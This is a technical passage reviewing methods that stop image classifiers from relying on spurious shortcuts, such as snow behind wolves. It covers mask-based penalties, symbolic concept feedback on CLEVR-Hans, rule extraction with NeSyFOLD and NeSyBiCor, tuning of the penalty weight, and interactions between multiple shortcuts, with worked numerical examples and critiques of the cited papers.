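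Cert-R4's advantage is clearest on the digits. On the leaves it is also the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, compared with 29 for Rand-R4 and 21 for the ordinary gradient penalty. On skin lesions, its lead of 0.6 points over the older combination is far smaller than its standard deviation of 9. The ranking of the R4 versions changes between datasets, so a user can't tell in advance which will work best.

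Cert-R4 is also the hardest to use. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and they report no Cert-R4 result for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Adv-R4 worked on ResNet-18 in a test with six ImageNet classes. The test used a score that compares the network's sensitivity to noise on the object and on the marked region. Adv-R4 raised the score from 48.5 to 68.5 and left accuracy at 99.1%. The ordinary gradient penalty raised the score only to 51.6 and lowered accuracy to 95.5%.

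### How much the masks contribute

Ghitu and colleagues also withheld some of the masks. With weight decay at its usual setting, the older methods had nearly the same worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST however few masks they received, but changing the weight decay had a large effect. Much of the benefit that earlier papers attributed to human masks may therefore have come from weight decay, which smooths the network. The number of masks mattered somewhat more on a harder dataset of skin pictures with planted colour patches.

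Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, and its accuracy collapsed only when no masks remained. Across their experiments, Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can work with masks for just 20% of the training pictures. That would greatly reduce the labour of drawing masks, which Heo and colleagues name as a limitation of the approach. Software can sometimes draw the masks, especially when the misleading feature always looks the same.

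Errors in the masks did more damage than missing masks. Masks that were too large did the most, because they covered part of the object and so penalised the network for using it. Misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, while masks that were too small had little effect. For wolves, this favours a mask that stays clear of the legs and tail over one that cuts into them. But a strip of unmarked snow around the paws may be enough to reveal the background, whereas the network can more easily do without part of a small grey square.

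Even a perfect mask covers only the features that someone has marked. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier research in which suppressing one shortcut made networks rely more on another. If an annotator marks the snow but overlooks a photographer's signature, penalising reliance on the snow can push the network towards using the signature instead.

### CLEVR-Hans and features that share the object's pixels

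Masks fail when the misleading feature lies on the object itself. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting give the example of handwritten digits where each digit has its own colour in training. A small network classified all the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer matched the digits. The heat map for a misread zero highlighted the zero. The network had used the right pixels, but it relied on their colour instead of the digit's shape, and no mask can separate the two.

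To study such cases, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans from CLEVR, a generator of artificial scenes with simple objects. Objects differ in shape, size, colour, material and position, and a combination of objects determines the class of the scene. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Objects that define it | Misleading feature in training | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
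| 1 | large cube and large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the cube has a random colour |
| 2 | small sphere and small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | the sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | none | same as in training |

Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test scenes. The validation scenes contain the same misleading features as the training scenes, so the shortcut can be detected only on the test scenes. A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with misleading features. Some of its class definitions involve counting or position.

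Stammer and colleagues' symbolic model has two modules. The concept module turns a picture into a table with one row per object and columns for attributes such as "cube", "large", "grey" and "metal". It uses Slot Attention, which divides the picture's features among a fixed number of slots, here ten, so that each slot can represent one object. The reasoning module then predicts the class from the table using a Set Transformer, a network whose prediction does not depend on the order of the rows.

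The explanation of an answer is another table, which gives the importance of each entry. Stammer and colleagues computed it with integrated gradients. With an empty table as the starting point, the importance of entry $z_j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(z)=z_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha,$$

where $g$ is the reasoning module. The integral averages the gradient along the path from the empty table to the real one, so it can register an effect that the gradient at the end of the path would miss.

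A person corrects the explanation by stating which entries should matter. If $A_{id}$ is 1 for the entries that belong to the true class rule of scene $i$ and 0 for the others, the training loss becomes

$$L=\text{label loss}+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\big(A_{id}-\hat e_{id}\big)^2,$$

where $\hat e_{id}$ is the importance that the model gives to entry $d$, leaving out negative values. The penalty raises the importance of "large" and "cube" for scenes of class 1 and lowers that of "grey". The general form of the loss also has a term for feedback on pixels, but Stammer and colleagues left it out for the symbolic model because the concept module already found the objects well.

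For comparison, they trained a plain convolutional network with and without pixel feedback, which consisted of outlines of the relevant objects. Accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3, averaged over five runs, was as follows:

| Model | Feedback | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Plain network | outlines of the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Symbolic model | none | 98.6% | 81.7% |
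| Symbolic model | true class rules | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The outlines made the plain network's heat maps highlight the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy, as one would expect if the fault lies in the cube's colour rather than its location. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same feedback raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so pixel feedback can help. The symbolic model improved from 91.0% to 95.0% on that dataset.

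The symbolic model's gain on CLEVR-Hans3 has two sources. It was already 11 points better than the plain network before any feedback. Its concept module had learned from the original CLEVR scenes, which had labels for every object's attributes and lacked the misleading combinations. The feedback added another 10 points, but it amounted to giving the model each class's definition. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the concept module's output with the true attributes, the corrected model became nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from misreading the objects.

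A test with a single rule is more relevant to snow, because people often know that a feature is irrelevant without being able to write down everything that defines the class. The rule was "never use grey", for all classes. It set $A_{id}$ to 1 for the grey entry of every object, and the penalty was the squared gradient of Ross and colleagues, applied to the table instead of to pixels:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_d\Big(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{ik}\Big)^2$$

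| | Class 1 | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 53.0% ± 9.6 | 81.7% ± 3.1 |
| "Never use grey" | 83.5% ± 8.4 | 83.3% ± 6.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. Accuracy on class 1, where grey was the misleading feature, improved by 30.5 points. The classes are equally large, so this alone should have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, but it rose by only 1.6. Classes 2 and 3 must therefore have become worse, and their average accuracy works out at 96.1% without the rule and 83.1% with it. Stammer and colleagues describe the effect on all classes as a minor advantage and do not discuss this loss. Perhaps the model, no longer able to rely on grey, relied more on the metal sphere in class 2, which the rule didn't mention.

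The rule also has the weakness of gradients. An object in the table is either grey or not, and a network can have a small gradient at both values and still give different answers for them. With an explicit table, one can enforce the rule more directly by changing "grey" to "red" for an object, running the reasoning module again and penalising any difference in its output. This is a background swap on symbols, and it needs no image editing.

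Applying the method to wolves would require a module that reliably lists the animal's parts and the background as separate entries. This is easy with artificial scenes, because the generator records every attribute. In photographs, a "hanging tail" entry might also respond to snow, and banning use of the snow entry would then have little effect.

### NeSyFOLD

Named concepts can also come from the trained network itself. Convolutional networks contain filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides over the picture or the previous layer's output and responds wherever a certain pattern appears. Filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to whole objects or their parts. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) turns these filters into predicates and learns rules from them.

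The system runs every training picture through the network and records how strongly each filter responds. A filter's output for one picture is a grid of numbers, which the system reduces to a single strength by adding the squares and taking the square root. Filter $k$ counts as active if its strength exceeds the threshold

$$\theta_k=\alpha\,\bar a_k+\gamma\,s_k,$$

where $\bar a_k$ is the filter's average strength over the training pictures and $s_k$ its standard deviation. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta used $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.7$. A filter with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 would thus be active above 9.5.

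The result is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each picture and a column for each filter. The program FOLD-SE-M learns rules from this table by adding conditions that cover many pictures of a class and few others, and then learning exceptions for the pictures that a rule covers by mistake. A rule might assign a picture to class 2 if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not, unless an exception applies.

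To replace the numbers with names, the system takes the pictures that activate a filter most strongly, finds the areas where it responds, and compares them with outlines of every object, labelled by people. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the filter is named "cabinets1_door1", because the name includes every concept that scores close to the top. In an example of a finished rule from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a picture shows a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. The survey adds that this approach suits convolutional networks better than transformers, because individual convolutional filters naturally detect local patterns.

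The rules can replace all the layers after the filters and classify new pictures. They become less accurate as the number of classes grows, because reducing each filter's output to "active" or "inactive" discards information. Even before that step, the network reached only 70% accuracy on ten kinds of indoor scene.

### NeSyBiCor

Ghosh and colleagues used rules to find a shortcut but repaired the network by other means. NeSyBiCor, by Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, connects the two steps more closely. It extracts rules with NeSyFOLD, lets a person list the concepts that each class should and should not use, and retrains the filters accordingly. The pictures come from Places, a large collection of scenes. The lists for five of the eight classes were:

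| Class | Desired concepts | Undesired concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed | floor, wall |
| Street | building | tree, sky |
| Forest road | tree | building, sky |
| Highway | road | tree, sky |
| Desert road | sand, ground, desert | building, sky |

The network cannot use the word "sky", so the system converts it into a concept vector. It takes the filters that have "sky" in their names and count in favour of the class in the extracted rules. For each filter, it averages the output grids over the ten pictures that activate that filter most, then averages the results over the filters. If no filter in the rules has "sky" in its name, there is no vector and the ban has no effect yet.

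Retraining adds the following term to the label loss:

$$\mathcal L_{SS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda_B\sum_{b\in B}\cos(r_j^i,r_b)-\lambda_G\sum_{g\in G}\cos(r_j^i,r_g)\Big]$$

Here $r_j^i$ is the output of filter $j$ for picture $i$, written as one long list, and $r_b$ and $r_g$ are the vectors of undesired and desired concepts. The cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The loss falls when filter outputs become less like the undesired concepts and more like the desired ones. Padalkar and colleagues set $\lambda_B$ to 0.05 and $\lambda_G$ to 0.001, so avoiding an undesired concept counted 50 times as much as adopting a desired one.

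The filters may learn a different version of the same shortcut. A network that can no longer use clear sky might detect dense clouds instead, which the original vector doesn't represent. The system therefore extracts new rules every five passes through the data, computes new vectors and averages them with the old ones. This can also catch an undesired concept missing from the initial rules.

The formula has two problems. The first is that it has no class index, although the classes' lists conflict: "tree" is desired for forest roads and undesired for streets, and "building" is the reverse. Read literally, the formula pushes every filter away from trees on every picture, even pictures of forest roads, and the much weaker pull towards trees cannot compensate. The text describes vectors for each class, so the software may apply each class's vectors only to pictures of that class, but a reader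 can't reproduce this from the equation.

The other problem is that the output grid of a single filter records where the filter responds but not what it responds to. Suppose a grid has only two cells, one for the top half of the picture and one for the bottom. The sky vector is close to (1, 0). A filter that detects treetops also has an output close to (1, 0), so its cosine with the sky vector is near 1 and the penalty treats it like a sky filter. A filter that detects sand has an output close to (0, 1) and avoids the penalty. Snow usually lies at the bottom of a picture, so a penalty for snow might fall on filters that detect a wolf's paws. Real grids are finer, but averaging over pictures and filters leaves mainly the typical position of the concept.

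Padalkar and colleagues tested the system on six sets of two or three classes, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test pictures per class. The table, from the 2024 version of the paper, gives the accuracy of the extracted rules and the share of decisions that involved an undesired concept, before and after retraining:

| Classes | Accuracy | Decisions with an undesired concept |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.86 → 0.78 | 66% → 47% |
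| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.91 → 0.93 | 36% → 1% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.79 → 0.74 | 67% → 29% |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.92 → 0.93 | 11% → 0% |
| Desert road, street | 0.97 → 0.97 | 46% → 0% |
| Desert road, highway | 0.86 → 0.86 | 46% → 36% |
| Mean | 0.89 → 0.87 | 45% → 19% |

Undesired concepts became rarer in every set. The rules lost little accuracy on average, but they lost 5 and 8 points on two of the three sets with three classes. Padalkar and colleagues expect the conflict between accuracy and the concept lists to grow with the number of classes.

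The share of undesired decisions is measured on the rules, which only approximate the network. Fidelity, the agreement between the rules and the network, fell from 0.90 to 0.83 on average, so after retraining the two gave different answers for about one picture in six. The network may still use the sky in ways that the rules no longer capture. The rules also shrank from an average of 29 conditions per set to 10. A shorter rule has fewer places where an undesired concept can occur, which would lower the share even if the network had changed little.

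The concept lists restrict only what counts in favour of a class. A rule that predicts "street" when a picture shows no sky does not violate the ban on sky for desert roads, even though the absence of sky can separate two classes just as well as its presence. Decisions that avoid undesired concepts also don't necessarily use desired ones. The share of decisions that used a desired concept and no undesired one fell from 82% to 60% for bathrooms and bedrooms, and from 47% to 29% for desert roads and highways. The remaining decisions used concepts on neither list.

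None of these tests measured robustness to a changed background. Padalkar and colleagues counted undesired decisions on the training pictures and measured accuracy on test pictures from the same collection. They suggest that rules with lower accuracy on Places might do better on pictures from another source, which is possible, but they did not test this. Testing on pictures of desert roads with the sky hidden, or of streets lined with trees, would have been a direct check.

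The method also depends on a person choosing the lists well. Padalkar and colleagues warn that if someone bans an essential concept, such as "bed" for bedrooms, training will steer the filters away from it, and they may not learn any other feature that distinguishes the class. They have no remedy for this yet. Essential concepts are harder to tell from background ones in scenes than in animals, because a bedroom consists largely of the things in it, including its walls and floor, whereas snow is not part of a wolf.

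## Setting the strength of the penalty and spotting harm

Even a useful rule needs a suitable penalty weight $w$, large enough to discourage the network from relying on snow but not so large that it classifies fewer pictures correctly. The usual method is to train the network several times with values such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, test each version on validation pictures and keep the best one.

### Validation pictures that share the shortcut

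The search goes wrong when the validation pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures. Suppose a penalty on snow has the following made-up effects:

| $w$ | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | Validation set with 95% usual backgrounds | Balanced validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 30% | **95.6%** | 64.5% |
| 1 | 96% | 70% | 94.7% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 91.9% | **91.0%** |
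| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The classifier does best on the biased validation set with no penalty, because snow is useful evidence in those pictures and a classifier that stops using it makes more mistakes. On a balanced set, $w=10$ works best.

The same thing happens with other settings. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, fell sharply when the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy. This tended to favour weaker regularisation (a general penalty on large weights) and longer training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), several methods reached their best worst-group accuracy early in training and then got worse. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered most. A comparison of penalty strengths can therefore mislead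 if one run stopped at a better moment than another.

### What a few counterexample images add

A small set of pictures showing huskies on snow and wolves on grass lets the search detect the improvement in the third row of the table. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) tested how well its method worked on Waterbirds with fewer labelled validation pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 89.8% after tuning on the full validation set with group labels, 88.4% with a tenth of it and 86.2% with a twentieth. However, tuning on the full set without group labels worked better than tuning on the small labelled subsets, so labelling a few pictures and discarding the rest is not worthwhile.

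Counterexamples can also be used in training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reweights the training data using a reference set of group-labelled pictures. With about 60 reference pictures, it reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Wrong class labels on 30% of the full reference set lowered the accuracy from 90.9% to 82.5%, so these labels are worth checking carefully.

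The set cannot be arbitrarily small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* deliberately kept the shortcut in its validation data and found that having so few minority pictures made the choice of settings unreliable. If a group has only two pictures, a classifier that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. If ten such classifiers guess independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right.

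*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning with many groups, recommends tuning on the overall loss when validation data are scarce, because the worst-group loss varies too much. When correcting a shortcut, this is safe only if the validation set is balanced across groups. With 15 pictures in each of four groups and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points for one group and 3.9 for the average of all four. The balanced average is therefore a more reliable basis for choosing $w$, and the separate group scores can then be used to spot serious harm.

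### Two identical features

A common hope is that general regularisation will remove the shortcut without anyone having to name it. Two features are enough to show why this fails. Let $U$ represent the animal's anatomy and $S$ the background. Both are $+1$ for every training wolf and $-1$ for every training husky, and the classifier computes

$$\hat y=\beta_u U+\beta_s S.$$

Since $U=S$ on every training picture, any two coefficients that add up to 1 reproduce the labels. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the coefficients, and an L2 penalty sums their squares. A third penalty, $\beta_s^2$, applies only to the named shortcut's coefficient.

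| $\beta_u$ | $\beta_s$ | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Penalty on $S$ alone | Output for a wolf on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The L1 penalty is the same for every split of weight between anatomy and background that has no negative coefficient, so it does not favor anatomy. The L2 penalty is lowest when each coefficient is 0.5, which leaves the classifier unable to classify a wolf on grass. Of the three penalties, only the one written in terms of $S$ favors the classifier that ignores the background.

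A stronger L2 penalty doesn't help. With squared error as the label loss, both coefficients become $1/(2+w)$. At $w=2$ each is 0.25, and the output for a wolf on grass is still 0. Penalizing $S$ alone gives $\beta_u=1$ and $\beta_s=0$ for any positive $w$, because the label loss and the penalty are both zero at that solution.

The generic penalties do even worse if the network registers snow more strongly than anatomy. If $S=3U$ in training, L2 lets snow contribute 90% of the output and L1 lets it contribute everything, because snow needs a smaller coefficient than anatomy to produce the same output.

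These training pictures do not distinguish anatomy from snow. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two accounts of cause and effect can produce the same training data but differ on which feature is stable. Generic regularisation can make coefficients smaller or more even, but choosing which one should be zero requires outside knowledge. If someone wrongly names $U$ as the shortcut, the penalty is just as decisive and gives all the weight to snow.

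### When regularisation strengthens the shortcut

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied the less extreme case in which people know some of the relevant features. They divided a classifier's inputs into known concepts $C$, unknown concepts $U$ and shortcuts $S$. In a bird picture, the known concepts might include wings and a beak. A pretrained network supplies further features, some of which really belong to the bird while others represent the background. Nobody can tell these apart in advance, so $U$ and $S$ arrive mixed together. A linear model then combines all three:

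$$\hat Y=\beta_c^\top C+\beta_u^\top U+\beta_s^\top S$$

Let $a$ be the sum of the sizes of the coefficients on $U$ and $S$, and $b^2$ the sum of the squared coefficients on $C$. Hong and colleagues compared five penalties:

| Penalty | Formula or weighting |
|---|---|
| L1 | $a$ |
| L2 | sum of the squared coefficients on $U$ and $S$ |
| EYE ("expert yielded estimates") | $a+\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ |
| Causal | squared coefficients, each divided by the probability that the feature causes the label |
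| Causal effect | squared coefficients, each divided by the feature's estimated effect on the label |

EYE favours expert-approved features because coefficients on $U$ and $S$ count twice in its formula. The two causal penalties work similarly, so the experiments included only the second.

Hong and colleagues argue that L1 and EYE can increase the weight on a shortcut, while L2 and the causal penalties can only reduce it. The first claim is right, although in their example for L1, as with the two identical features, L1 permits the bad outcome without favouring it. The claim about L2 does not hold for individual coefficients. Suppose the label equals $U$, and $S$ has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without a penalty, the coefficients on $U$ and $S$ are 1 and 0. With L2 at a strength of 0.1, they become 0.725 and 0.225, so the penalty makes the model use a shortcut that it was not using before.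 The proof shows that certain combinations of coefficients shrink, not that each coefficient does.

One of their synthetic experiments shows how L1 can actively prefer the shortcut. The label and the shortcut were

$$Y=4C_1-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2,\qquad S=-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2.$$

The model can therefore predict the label from $C_1$ and $S$ alone. With the inputs on a common scale, the L1 penalty is $1+2=3$ for using the two true features and 2.29 for replacing both with the shortcut. L2 spreads the weight across the features, so the shortcut accounts for about half of the prediction. A classifier may rely on snow for the same reason, since one background feature can replace several details of a wolf's body.

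Hong and colleagues recommend standardising features, which removes the advantage of a strongly registered shortcut but not the advantage in this example. They argue that standardising is enough for L1 and EYE, but they assume that the shortcut's coefficients on $C$ and $U$ add up to 1. If $C$ and $U$ are independent, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 instead.

Whether a penalty worked depended on what the shortcut $S$ duplicated. When $S$ was a mixture of known concepts, all the penalties worked in a linear model, because the model could use those concepts without being penalized. In a small neural network, L1, L2 and EYE failed even in this case. When $S$ contained unknown concepts, or was the label plus random noise, only the causal effect penalty worked.

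In a further experiment, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between $U$ and $S$ in training and made the shortcut random in the test data. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data:

| Training correlation of $U$ and $S$ | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
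| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

At the highest correlation, the error with L2 was six times as large as with no penalty, and with EYE it was 25 times as large. Training error did not reveal this harm, since it was at most 0.00003 in every case. L1 did much better here than in the previous example. It tends to ignore a shortcut that would add more coefficient weight than it replaces, whereas L2 spreads weight over anything correlated with the label.

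The causal effect penalty's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand. They gave the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other feature an effect of 1, so the penalty fell on the shortcut 1,000 times as heavily. This makes it another form of the penalty that names $S$. The result shows how valuable correct knowledge is, but it doesn't show that the method can find the shortcut.

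### Suppressing useful features

A penalty that cannot distinguish $U$ from $S$ also suppresses true features. When the shortcut duplicated unknown concepts, L1 and EYE pushed the coefficients on those concepts close to zero. Hong and colleagues found similar over-regularisation in two tasks on real data. The first used coloured handwritten digits, with the colour matching the label in training and reversed in the test. The second was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the shortcut. In both, every penalty except the causal effect penalty concentrated the coefficients on unknown concepts near zero while constraining those on the shortcut less.

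A strong penalty did not harm digit classification because the known concepts were enough to classify the digits. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by nearly 0.9. On the sentence task, strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but also made the predictions worse. In a third task, predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, it was difficult to suppress ten artificial shortcuts that were closely correlated with the answer.

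General weight decay carries the same risk, as Ghitu and colleagues also argue. A specific rule can do similar damage if it bans something essential, such as the bed in a bedroom. The typical sign is a drop in accuracy on both usual and unusual backgrounds.

### Known concepts and the EYE penalty

EYE had performed much better in earlier work. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) considered a shortcut that duplicates a known concept. If $Y=C+U$ and $C=S$ in training, then $(1-t)C+U+tS$ fits the training data perfectly for any $t$. L2 gives $t=0.5$, while EYE gives $t=0$ because it penalizes the known concept less. In the example with anatomy and snow, neither feature is on the approved list, so EYE, like L1, would not favor either one.

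Their method assumes that the known concepts do not change when the shortcut changes, and that the shortcut adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. Hong and colleagues' failures with unknown concepts occurred in cases that violate the second assumption, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Wang and colleagues also use biased validation data, but they choose the largest penalty strength whose accuracy is not statistically worse than an ordinary model's, rather than the strength with the highest accuracy. This method needs no counterexamples, but it relies on the second assumption. In the made-up search at the start, a tolerance of one percentage point would select $w=1$, which is better than 0 but still too weak, because giving up snow lowers accuracy on the biased pictures.

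The method was tested on photographs of 200 bird species. The shortcut was the amount of visual noise, which was deliberately linked to species through the known concepts. The concept detector had been trained on pictures without this link.

| Model | Test with the shortcut | Test without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Network and concepts, no EYE penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
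| Network and concepts, with EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Concepts first, then a network for the remaining error | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Adding reliable concepts recovered 13.9 percentage points of accuracy on the clean pictures, and the EYE penalty recovered another 5.5 without lowering accuracy on the biased pictures. The last model did just as well without EYE, but it is vulnerable when the unknown concepts are correlated with the shortcut.

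The approach also worked with faulty knowledge. It kept outperforming the alternatives as Wang and colleagues replaced more and more of the concepts with random numbers, until no real ones remained. It worked with concept detectors trained on biased pictures too, except when the bias was extreme.

An experiment on chest X-rays made a patient's sex a shortcut for excess fluid in the lungs, with a training correlation of 0.65. The EYE model performed consistently better than the others, but every model got much worse when the correlation was reversed. Sex added information that the concepts lacked, which again broke the second assumption. So for wolves, a penalty like EYE will work best if the part detectors are good enough to make snow redundant.

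### A second shortcut

Correcting one shortcut can make errors caused by another more common. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, the benchmark of city and country cars, to study this. Each car's background and accompanying object match its class in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which they gave labels for one or both shortcuts. The table shows how far accuracy fell when each cue conflicted with the car:

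| Training | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | **26.9** | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | **31.4** | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting only the background more than doubled the drop caused by a conflicting object, and correcting only the object doubled the drop caused by a conflicting background. Both corrections would have looked successful in a test of the targeted shortcut alone.

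Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where networks had learned to associate a Chinese watermark with cardboard boxes. Adding the watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on boxes by 30 points, and by 36 points in networks trained to avoid texture or background shortcuts. This evidence is weaker because the six-point difference amounts to only three of ImageNet's 50 validation pictures per class.

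Alavi explains the effect with a model in which each feature adds a fixed amount of evidence if it agrees with the label and subtracts that amount if it conflicts. The answer is right if the total is positive. For example, a wolf's anatomy might count for 3, snow for 4 and a photographer's signature for 2.

| Wolf picture | No correction | Signature corrected | Snow corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
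| On grass, with signature | 1 | **−1** | 5 | 3 |
| On snow, no signature | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| On grass, no signature | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Correcting only the signature shortcut makes the classifier get the first picture wrong, because it still responds to snow and the signature no longer compensates. In this model, the worst group never gets worse as training covers more shortcuts, though other groups can. Correcting only the snow shortcut is enough to make all three answers right, because the anatomy then outweighs the signature.

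Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, and corrected each by training networks on pictures in which it was randomly changed. Correcting the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a conflicting watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a conflicting background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction and 98.2% with both.

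Li and colleagues train a separate final layer for each type of altered picture, and another layer to estimate which one suits a new picture. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires a list of shortcut types, but not a label for every picture. A shortcut missing from the list may be hard to notice if several cues duplicate each other, because changing one of them rarely changes the answer. Alavi found that measuring the change in the network's logit revealed eight such shortcuts, while counting changed answers revealed none in three of five runs.

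### Wrong and incomplete rules

Incomplete knowledge also leaves less room for mistakes. Alavi's system asks the network to give the same answer after an edit that should not matter, which enforces an irrelevance rule through examples. A wrong edit replaces the bird with one of the other class but keeps the old label, so it teaches the network that the bird is irrelevant. In the linear model with balanced classes, the share of wrong edits must stay below

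$$\delta^*=\frac{p-q}{2p-1}.$$

Here $p$ is how often the true feature agrees with the label. If one shortcut remains uncorrected, $q$ is how often it agrees with the label, and if none remain, $q=0.5$. For $p=0.99$ and $q=0.95$, the limit is about 4%. Once training covers every shortcut, the limit rises to 50%.

Deep networks had no such sharp limit, but they showed the same difference. When only the background was corrected, making 5% of the edits wrong lowered worst-group accuracy on the modified Waterbirds from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both shortcuts were corrected, accuracy was still 85.9% with 10% of the edits wrong. Removing the extra penalty for inconsistent answers raised this accuracy to 96.9%, so a strong penalty can amplify errors in the knowledge it relies on. A less reliable rule should therefore have a smaller $w$.

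One can quickly estimate how reliable the rule is by drawing 50 random pictures on which the penalty is active and checking whether the penalty's correction is right for each. If all 50 are right, the true error rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on counterexamples hardly change as $w$ rises | The penalty is almost zero on the training pictures | Add unlabelled counterexamples or penalise the background directly |
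| The search always selects the smallest $w$ | The validation pictures share the shortcut | Tune on a balanced set that includes counterexamples |
| The best $w$ changes from run to run | Too few counterexamples | Collect more and average over groups and runs |
| Accuracy falls in every group | The penalty suppresses useful features | Lower $w$, check the masks and limit the penalty to the named shortcut |
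| The network satisfies the rule but rarely predicts the class | Empty satisfaction | Record which side of the rule changes and write rules for both classes |
| Part scores rise where the part is absent | A reasoning shortcut | Freeze the part detector or add part labels |
| One mismatched group improves and another gets worse | A second shortcut | Test every combination of cues and correct the strongest first |
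| Errors on counterexamples increase with $w$ | A wrong rule, or a generic penalty that favours the shortcut | Audit 50 active cases, correct the rule and name the shortcut |

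## Judging whether the rules made the classifier more robust

Papers on training with logical rules often conclude that the rules made a classifier more robust. "Robust" can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Robust to | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Some training pictures have the wrong label | Test pictures have the usual backgrounds |
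| Adversarial attack | Someone alters a test picture slightly to change the answer | The training labels are right, and the animal keeps its background |
| A broken spurious correlation | Test pictures include more wolves on grass and huskies on snow | The labels are right, and nobody has tampered with the pictures |

A classifier that no longer relies on snow in the background is robust when the spurious correlation between snow and the label breaks. Many of the favourable results for rules instead concern robustness to wrong labels or attacks.

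### Wrong labels

*Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) tested whether rules about parts protect a system from labelling errors. Its dataset, PASCAL-Part, contains 10,103 photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects and their parts and recorded which part belongs to which object. Merging detailed labels such as "left lower leg" and "left upper leg" gave 20 kinds of whole object and 39 kinds of part.

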